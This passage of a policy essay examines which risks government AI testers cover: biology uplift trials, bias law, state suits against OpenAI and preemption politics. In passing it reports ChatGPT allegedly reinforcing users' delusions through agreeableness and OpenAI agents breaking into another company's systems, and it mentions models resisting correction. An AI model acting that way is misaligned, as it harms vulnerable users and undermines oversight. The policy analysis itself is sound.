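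Independence is a better reason for governments to test ordinary hacking skills. In 2026, Anthropic made strong claims about the abilities of a model that it withheld from public release. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf complained that the company had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates, and that experts could not check its claims without at least a limited release. Another expert in the same article thought the claims looked substantial. A government body with access to the model could have compared it with existing tools.

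But independence is also a reason to check what companies report about bias or deception. A company that accepts government cyber tests because they are independent needs another reason to exclude bias and deception.

The case for government testing in biology falls between the cases for nuclear and cyber. Governments hold secrets about past weapons programmes, but Anthropic first noticed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement in biology through its own tests, and private and nonprofit groups have run some of the most informative studies.

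### Why testers might keep to severe, measurable harms

A shortage of testers could be that other reason. OpenAI adopted a version of this argument as policy a month after Lehane's reply to the White House. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how it prepares for new capabilities that could cause severe harm. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, gives five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with earlier technology) and "instantaneous or irremediable" (too fast to stop or impossible to repair afterwards).

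OpenAI wrote these criteria for its own staff and did not present them as advice to governments. Applied to a public testing body, they would support an argument like this:

1. Government testers have too few people and too little access to models to test for everything.
2. They should start with the harms that would do the most damage and that nobody could repair after a model's release.
3. A test is worth running only if it can measure the risk well enough to affect a decision.
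4. CBRN and cyber risks are both severe and measurable, and other risks are not.
5. So government testers should keep to CBRN and cyber risks.

Government testers have been short of resources and time. IFP wrote that many important questions went unanswered because no one in government had the resources to answer them, and the two institutes had only brief access to the models they tested together in 2024.

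There is also a good case for giving priority to harms that can't be undone. If a model gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers, its developer can find and correct the problem after release, and discrimination laws may cover some of the damage. Correcting a model would not stop a virus that someone had already made with its help and spread. Testing for that risk before release is therefore more valuable than testing for the bias, even if the bias is far more likely.

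However, the criterion can exclude too much. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he could find only one technical reason why OpenAI's framework left out persuasion, which was its requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the idea behind the requirement, since people can often deal with a harm once it starts. But he argued that mass persuasion might be impossible to reverse, because the people persuaded would no longer want to reverse it. He also objected that the framework covered only "specific named and measurable things" and would miss dangers that nobody had yet described.

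The claim that CBRN risks can be measured is the most doubtful part of the argument. Biological risk is a good test of this claim because companies and researchers have put so much work into measuring it.

### How researchers measure uplift

"Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get without it. A model that can answer hard questions about viruses adds little to the danger if a search engine already provides the same answers. Researchers therefore give the same tasks to two groups of people with little experience in biology, one with the internet and the other with both the internet and AI models. The difference in their results is the uplift.

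Studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks need a comparison group that works without them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and found that the first, from 2023, had no such group. In that study, a few small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. RAND, a research organisation, then ran a similar exercise with 45 people and an internet-only group, and found no statistically significant uplift. OpenAI also found no statistically significant uplift in a study with 100 people. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was statistically significant.

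All these exercises tested planning and information gathering, not whether a novice could carry out the plan in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of that question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

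The participants had to complete five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to choose, though they could try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

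Few people in either group completed the central tasks: four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, so the models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models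 made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, had a seat on its advisory board and was consulted on parts of the design. Its members had an interest in the result. But the funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which makes it harder to shape a result afterwards.

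### Why the measured answer depends on the test

The same generation of models looked far more dangerous in a study of computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer hard questions and solve problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best possible results from the models.

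Both studies could be right. Their results might differ because of "tacit knowledge", the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and cannot easily learn from a text. If so, models could keep getting better at answering questions without making novices much more dangerous.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different explanation for part of the gap. Their group, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, many people in the model group who seemed to have chosen the right materials had ordered several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, up to 41% of them did. Previously, it had seemed that 56 people chose the right materials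 and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the others failed because of poor practical skills.

Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. A new trial might still not find large uplift, since novices would still have to do the laboratory work. But the reassuring result came from mid-2025 models, which were well out of date by the time of the new analysis in November 2026. Hong and colleagues had warned against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

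Others have questioned how much a lack of technical experience ever protected against misuse. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Neither argument is a measurement of uplift, but both are reasons to be cautious about generalizing from a null result on one set of tasks.

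### When severity and measurability conflict

Even a perfect uplift study would leave most of the risk unmeasured. A simple model shows why. Let *n* be the number of people who try to carry out a biological attack in a year, *p* the chance that each would succeed without AI, *u* the factor by which a model raises that chance, and *h* the harm from a successful attack. If the model does not also tempt more people to try, then:

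extra expected harm per year = *n* × *p* × (*u* − 1) × *h*

An uplift study estimates *u*. Suppose *u* is 1.4, close to the estimate for a typical task in the laboratory trial, so that the model raises the chance of a successful attack by 40%, and that such an attack would kill a million people. If the yearly chance of an attack without AI were one in a thousand, the model would add 400 expected deaths a year. If it were one in a million, the model would add 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same trial result is compatible with either a grave danger or a slight one. No test of a model can distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how many people want to carry out such an attack and how capable those people are.

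Peppin and colleagues called for researchers to study the whole chain of steps in an attack, from intention to release, including access to materials and facilities. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviewed the newer work to see how far its measurements are from an estimate of real risk. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, both of which an attacker would have to do.

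Even real users' requests can be hard to judge. Anthropic's September 2026 report described a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic blocked the request, according to Ortutay. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes a report that the company could not tell whether the work in the biological research cases was legitimate.

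Social harms are often easier to demonstrate than weapons or cyber threats. The UK AISI's career-advice test required no laboratory or secret information, and anyone with access to the model could repeat it. The test clearly showed the model giving unequal advice, though it is harder to say how much such advice harms a real teenager.

A testing body that ranked risks strictly by how well it could measure them might put bias ahead of biological weapons. One that ranked them by severity would put biological weapons near the top, but it would also have to consider loss of control, which some researchers think could be at least as bad and which is also hard to measure. The companies' list follows only if testers let severity make up for weak measurement for weapons but not for loss of control. A company could defend that choice by arguing that weapons tests are more mature, since an uplift trial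 at least has a clear comparison group. That argument supports spending more on weapons tests now, but it doesn't justify ending work on better methods for testing other risks.

The word "demonstrable" has the same problem. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AISI to CAISI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". Taken literally, the phrase would exclude some of the weapons risks it was presumably meant to cover, because nobody can fully demonstrate a biological attack without carrying one out.

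### The objection that weapons fears are overstated

Some critics think the companies chose the wrong risks. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that popular fears about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". Their review was careful, though a few of its authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers with an interest in the subject. They were judging the models of that time and called for better studies of future ones. In their desk study, Zhang and colleagues have since found the kind of knowledge uplift that the early studies had not, but nobody has yet shown a comparable effect in the laboratory.

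The AI Now Institute's criticism is broader. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) called the focus on CBRN weapons "hypothetical and narrow" and argued that it drew attention away from what armed forces already do with AI. Their main concern was surveillance and target selection. Developers train commercial models on large amounts of personal data, and an adversary might use those models to find or track people. This too is a national-security risk, but none of the companies' replies asked government testers to look for it, so by this account their list was too narrow even as a list of security threats.

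In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) objected that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which are acceptable, using speculative dangers and a supposed arms race with China to justify their choices. They credited the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr with the view that experts should estimate a danger and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

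This criticism applies to the argument from severity. Whether a small chance of an epidemic deserves more testing than widespread unfairness is a value judgement, and a company's technical staff have no special authority to make it for the public. But the criticism also supports government testing of weapons risks, because otherwise the companies would keep making the estimates alone.

Other critics say that security work has crowded out research on harms that people already suffer. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* describes how a working group on society and technology became one on safety and security, after an unaddressed warning that bias affected every part of its work. The article presents this as an early sign of a wider shift in which years of research on "well-documented AI harms" were cast aside. This example doesn't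 show how much of the shift was due to fear of weapons, and the article also blames CAISI's pursuit of innovation.

The best reply to these critics is that even an unlikely biological attack is worth testing for, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a few specialists and some laboratory time. Much of the evidence that the fears were exaggerated also comes from such tests. Without them, the public would have only the companies' warnings and the critics' doubts. Withdrawing government testers would also leave developers to judge nuclear risks without the knowledge to do so.

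That reply justifies weapons tests but not an exclusive focus on them, and it does not address the complaint about crowding out, which is about budgets. How serious that problem is depends on what the tests compete for. Weapons tests and tests like the British career-advice experiment compete for money, management attention and time with an unreleased model, but rarely for the same experts. Weapons tests need people with security clearances, specialists in biology or nuclear engineering, and sometimes a laboratory, while a test like the career-advice experiment needs social scientists and a few thousand prompts.

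Not all critics of the weapons focus want governments to test for loss of control instead. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Khlaaf blamed "a task with poor parameters" rather than an AI acting outside human control, according to the AI Now Institute. A government that accepted all of her criticism would test more for surveillance and everyday failures, but might still not test whether a model resists correction.

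## Whether existing law covers bias and other social harms

Secrecy and severity may explain why governments should test models for weapons risks, but not who should deal with the other harms a model can do. One answer is that regulators and courts already deal with them. On this view, bias, deception of customers and harm to users depend on what a company builds with a model and how people use it, so a body that tests models doesn't need to test for them. Elizabeth Kelly made a version of this argument when she ran the US AISI, and Uber made another in 2025. Google stated it most clearly in its reply to the White House.

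### The argument from use

Google wanted governments to regulate specific applications of AI, "building upon existing sectoral rules", and to intervene directly only where they demonstrably had to. It pointed out that an autocorrect feature does not carry the same risks as an application used in an emergency room. Health regulators know what a dangerous mistake looks like in a hospital, which people who test general-purpose models usually don't.

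In its reply, Google also argued that the company with the most control over a step in a system's life should be responsible for that step. It said a model's developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over what a deployer, the company that puts the model to use, does with it, so deployers are often best placed to manage the risks and monitor the results. In Google's view, developers should give deployers the documentation they need to obey the law, but should not be responsible for misuse by customers.

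Elsewhere in the reply, Google wrote that government evaluations were particularly valuable where the government had "unique expertise", such as national security. An official who accepted both points would probably leave weapons to the government testers and bias to the sector regulators, though Google did not conclude that the testers should ignore bias.

Google is right that much of the harm depends on how a model is used, but it was writing about regulation and liability, and a voluntary test creates neither. A public body could publish how a model scores older and younger job applicants without making anyone liable for the result. The argument about control also depends on the developer and the deployer being different companies. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it can see how people use the product and can change it.

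Weapons risks depend on how a model is used, just as bias does, so that dependence is not a reason to treat them differently. Whether a model's knowledge of chemistry hurts anyone depends on who asks and what they do next, yet the companies supported testing the model on its own for that risk. A better reason is that bias is easier to undo than an epidemic, but how much easier depends on how well the law works in practice.

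### A hiring tool built on a general model

Suppose a software company rents a frontier model and uses it to build a tool that reads and ranks job applications. An employer adds its own criteria, and a recruiter interviews the top-ranked applicants.

A tester with access only to the bare model could adapt the British career-advice test by taking several thousand applications, changing only the applicant's name or year of graduation, and asking the model to score each version several times. A consistent difference in the scores would have to come from the changed detail. Every company that had built a hiring tool on the same model would then have reason to suspect that its tool had the same bias.

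The same test would miss problems that arise in the finished tool. Suppose the employer tells the tool to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, and 500 men and 500 women apply. The tool passes 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%), so women pass at 60% of the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines since 1978, a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Yet the model might still score identical applications the same whatever the name, because the disparity comes from applying the employer's criterion to men and women with different work histories.

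The opposite can happen too. A model that marks down foreign names may do little damage in a tool that removes names first.

| Question | Test of the bare model | Test of the deployed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the name change the score? | Can show this across thousands of applications | Can show this for one employer's settings |
| Do the employer's criteria screen out one group? | Cannot show this | Can show this, given data on real applicants |
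| Does the recruiter correct the ranking or just follow it? | Cannot show this | Can show this, if the employer keeps records |
| Might other companies' tools have the same problem? | Can give them a reason to check | Says little about them |

A public tester could also detect small effects that most employers could not. Suppose the model lowers women's pass rate from 50% to 45%. With 100 men and 100 women applying, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven percentage points, so the employer could not tell whether the tool was at fault. If the tester used 10,000 of each, the typical chance gap would be 0.7 points, and the effect would be clear. A five-point difference matters more if hundreds of employers use the same model than if only one does.

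The main federal law on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces. It forbids deliberate discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin. It also forbids "disparate impact", which means using a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason. Other federal laws cover age and disability. Some states have added their own rules. In Illinois, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act on AI in employment took effect in January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website.

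So the law does cover the hiring tool, but usually only after it has rejected someone. That person may not know that software ranked the applications, and will rarely know how other applicants fared. In April 2025, soon after Google sent its reply, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, though rejected applicants could still sue. Those rules fit this example best because an AI model is more likely to discriminate by accident than because its developer meant it to.

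### The case for testing as well as enforcement

In its own reply to the White House, the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed with Google about the value of sector regulators (CDT, 2025). It wanted them to issue guidance, adapt their rules to AI and enforce them. It also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, against companies that sold AI systems unfit for their purpose or deceived customers about what the systems could do.

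CDT did not think this removed the need for public work on measuring bias. NIST writes voluntary standards and has no regulatory power, so its work would support the regulators without competing with them. CDT pointed out that different ways of measuring a quality such as fairness can lead to different interpretations of the same system. In the hiring example, a tester who swapped names would call the model fair, while one who compared pass rates would object to the tool. CDT argued that small businesses in particular need outside expertise to assess the tools they buy.

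CDT also wanted federal agencies to test their own AI systems for bias before and after putting them to use. It warned that a biased system in police work could send investigators after the wrong suspect, and an innocent person could lose their liberty. CDT based much of its case on President Trump's first term, when the White House issued guidance telling agencies to consider fairness and non-discrimination in the private sector's use of AI. A company that wanted to raise bias with the new administration could have cited the same guidance.

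This is a strong answer to the idea that enforcement makes measurement unnecessary, but weaker support for having government staff test each frontier model for bias before release. CDT mostly asked for methods and standards. Employers and private auditors could apply these to finished products without the government having access to unreleased models.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of Platformer's reporting, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks.

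The states suing OpenAI rely on their consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

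These cases partly support Google's argument. The states could sue under general consumer law without waiting for a statute on chatbots. The issue was not confined to one party, since seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans. But the states acted almost four years after ChatGPT's release, by which time Florida had sued, in June, and people had brought dozens of private suits. The states allege harm that has already happened, so if they win, the safeguards will protect only later users.

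Earlier government testing could have helped with part of the problem. The British testers' 2024 jailbreak tests included suicide and self-harm, so they were able to test for such harms. But the states describe a tendency to agree with vulnerable people, which may appear without a jailbreak. Testers could look for it by simulating a distressed teenager over hundreds of messages and counting how often the model encouraged a delusion. They would still miss faults in age checks or parental controls, which are part of the product rather than the model.

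The testers could not have blocked a release, so a bad result would have had an effect only if OpenAI acted on it or the testers published it. A published result might also have helped the states later, because a deception case depends partly on whether a company's claims about its product were true. Without one, the states must rely largely on the company's own tests and on evidence from people who were harmed.

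Government testing would probably miss some chatbots. The two institutes concentrated on frontier models, the most capable of their time, but a companion service, which offers users an artificial friend, can run on a less capable one. A testing body could still publish a test, such as one for how a chatbot responds to a child who talks about suicide, and a regulator or parents' group could run it on any companion service.

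### Colorado's attempt to act before the harm

Colorado tried to make companies look for discrimination in advance. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems, those used for important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. The law required developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The law also required them to manage risks and assess the systems' effects. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

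On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's law, arguing, among other things, that developing an AI model is a form of expression. Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's Civil Rights Division, accused states like Colorado of forcing "woke DEI ideology" into AI products.

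According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), this was the Trump administration's first step in court to limit states' power over AI. Colorado's attorney general joined the two sides in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. The state could not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in that legislative session, until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction.

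Colorado's legislature passed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it on 14 May. According to a law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law replaces the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments mainly with notices and rights for the people affected.

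From January 2027, the employer in the hiring example would have to tell applicants that it was using the tool. If the tool materially influenced a decision to reject someone, the employer would have to explain the tool's part in that decision within 30 days. The applicant could correct false personal data and ask for a person to reconsider, as far as that was commercially reasonable. The toolmaker would have to give the employer documentation on the tool's known limitations and risks, but no one would have to test the tool for bias.

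The developer of the underlying model might not have to provide the documentation, because the law exempts developers whose components end up in such a tool without their actual knowledge. If a software company built the hiring tool without telling the developer, the exemption would probably apply. This follows Google's principle that responsibility should go with control, but the employer would then have no right under this law to information about bias in the model itself.

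Only the attorney general can enforce the law's new duties, and the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, and a court divides the blame between the developer and the deployer. In practice, Colorado moved from preventing discrimination to helping people discover and challenge it afterwards.

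The details of Colorado's rules were still in dispute in October 2026. The state's attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least a year before companies had to comply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was still suspended.

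The Justice Department's position is a serious problem for the existing-law argument. Most discrimination by a general-purpose model is probably unintentional. If courts accept that a state cannot require companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, the law will cover much less bias than the companies say it does.

Colorado had reasons to retreat besides the lawsuit. The governor had doubts when he signed the first law in 2024, and his office said that a similar plan for revising it had support from both consumer advocates and industry. None of the four full replies to the White House came from xAI, so its lawsuit does not show that Google or OpenAI relied on laws they were trying to defeat. But both companies had asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

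Public testing could have answered one of the practical objections to Colorado's first law, that it was too complex and burdensome, but not the constitutional objections. If NIST had published good bias tests and results for the main models, a small employer could have started its assessment from those.

A narrower state law has done better so far. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which means creating fake nude images of real people. xAI sued almost three months later, days before the ban was due to take effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the court's finding that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. Minnesota regulated one specific use, much as Google had recommended, but it had to write a new law to do so, after the images had spread. A tester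 could have checked beforehand whether an image model would produce them.

### Political bias as a federal concern

The administration addressed some kinds of bias through federal purchasing rules rather than leaving them to sector regulators. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which covers historical and scientific accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", under which developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them.

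The president left the details to procurement rules, and in December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Vendors could show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or evaluation results. The government therefore made avoiding political bias a condition of sale but relied heavily on vendors for the evidence.

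A year later, the FTC proposed to treat undisclosed ideological steering as deception. A company that skewed its model's answers to serve hidden political aims might violate Section 5, because customers expect objectivity. Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits would not count, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. President Trump had ordered the policy statement in December 2025 and asked the FTC to explain how its powers might override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

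The FTC used Colorado's original law as its example, although the legislature had replaced it weeks earlier. The agency wrote that the law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' answers to suit the state's ideology. Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* noted that the law had not expressly required ideological bias, though it did require measures against discrimination. EPIC (2026) objected that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law that protects consumers.

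These measures are hard to reconcile with the claim that bias can be judged only in a finished product. The order applies to the model itself, even though political slant also depends on use and matters more in a tool for writing news than in one for writing software. To check for slant, a tester would ask the same question about politicians from each party and compare the answers, much as the British testers compared advice to richer and poorer teenagers. Federal testers later did something similar when they examined Chinese models for state narratives. Methods for finding one kind of bias could therefore have been used to find others, and the administration's choice between kinds of bias was political.

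That choice also points to the best reason for keeping government testers away from bias. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, warned in a joint comment that the proposed statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC an arbiter of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that vague rules would let officials put improper pressure on developers. A testing body without power to punish anyone would pose less of a constitutional problem, but a bad score from a government laboratory could still pressure developers, and each administration could change what counted as bias. Publishing the methods would reduce this danger, because outsiders could repeat the tests and check whether the government had chosen its questions to get the result it wanted.

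## How the request matched the politics of 2025

President Trump took up political bias in AI before any leading developer told him what to test. In his executive order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he said that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

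He did not mention the US AISI. But President Biden had issued his October 2024 memorandum, which listed what the institute should test, to fulfil part of the revoked order, so the review covered the memorandum too. Both the weapons tests and the permission to examine bias were therefore open to revision six weeks before Anthropic sent the first of the four full replies. In those weeks the administration made it plain that it disliked "safety" and fairness work, but it was much less clear about whether it would keep the institute.

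### Signals from Washington

On 11 February, Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Washington Times (2025). The law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities as removing ideological bias, American leadership in the technology, light regulation and growth that helps workers. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his caveat that not all safety concerns would "go out the window".

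The US AISI's staff were not invited to Paris (Axios, 2025), and a week later they were expecting to lose their jobs. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST was about to fire its probationary employees, including most of the institute's staff, because the institute was so new. A government-wide rule for cutting recent hires would have hit it hard whatever officials thought of its work. Howard Lutnick, who was about to run the Commerce Department, seemed to value that work. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI (Fortune, 2025).

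Officials were more consistent about fairness. In early March, according to WIRED, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought. NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. The agreement covered the partners' work and did not determine what the institute's own staff would test. Still, a company that read it would have had little reason to expect officials to welcome a request for bias tests.

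### Britain drops bias

The British government had by then gone further in public. On 14 February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study "the most serious risks", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. None of the American companies asked government testers to look for fraud or child abuse.

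Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both claims conflict with the institute's 2023 remit, which included biased outputs and discrimination, and with its tests of career advice and image generators. They better fit its main published evaluations, which had left out societal impacts since May 2024.

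Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned" by the change. He told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether anyone else in government planned to address the harms that the government's institute was dropping. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that businesses adopt AI responsibly. This was a version of the existing-law argument, with department programmes in place of regulators. Both programmes might do some good, but they leave the same gap, because neither involves testing a frontier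 model before its release.

Kyle dropped bias from the institute's remit but kept misalignment. He ended his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country could not afford to ignore this. The British government therefore still counted loss of control as a security risk after narrowing its institute's remit to security, and the American companies could have done the same a few weeks later.

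Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government on the day of the renaming. The agreement concerned public services, scientific research and economic growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would also keep working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities. Despite the timing, nothing in the announcement connects Anthropic with the decision on bias.

### The exchange OpenAI proposed

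The companies wrote to the White House between 6 and 14 March. Only OpenAI's reply asked for something in return for testing. Lehane wanted federal law to override state law on the same matter, known as preemption, for companies that voluntarily let the government examine their models. These companies would go through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department, perhaps a "reimagined" US AISI, and preemption would be part of a broader protection from legal liability.

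In an interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be worse than a federal review.

Lehane described the "state stuff" he wanted to escape both broadly and narrowly in the proposal. Near the start, he presented government access as an exchange for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to bias. In the detailed list that follows, he asked for preemption only of state rules that "focus on frontier model security", and gave as his example SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

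Suppose one state wants developers to test their largest models for help with weapons, another wants employers to audit hiring software, and a third wants labels on deepfakes. All three bills would count towards the 781, but the detailed request would cover only the weapons bill. The detailed request is the better guide to what OpenAI was asking for because it sets out what a participating company would receive. The larger number made the problem look bigger, and it included many proposals that would never become law.

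There is a reasonable case for the narrower version. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts, who supports preemption, argued that companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards and that states are poorly equipped to regulate a technology bound up with national security. His point about states is fair for weapons tests, because states have no access to nuclear secrets. Roberts described a form of preemption that would cover the training, testing and release of frontier models but leave states free to restrict uses, such as AI in job interviews. He warned that the line between models and uses might be hard to draw.

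The two sides of the exchange did not match. A state law on frontier model security could cover loss of control, and the state could enforce it. The federal tests would be voluntary, and the only risks from American models that Lehane named were cyber and CBRN. He made taking part the condition for protection and did not say that a company would lose that protection after a bad result. A developer could therefore have been excused from a binding state rule on loss of control by agreeing to an optional federal test for something else. Narrowing the federal test would further reduce what the developer gave in return.

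The Commerce Department could not have made this deal alone, because preemption would need an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. Google also asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, but did not propose it as a reward for testing. It wanted a national framework "focused on protecting national security", so its plan would also have let federal security rules displace state rules that might be broader.

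### CAISI's mandate

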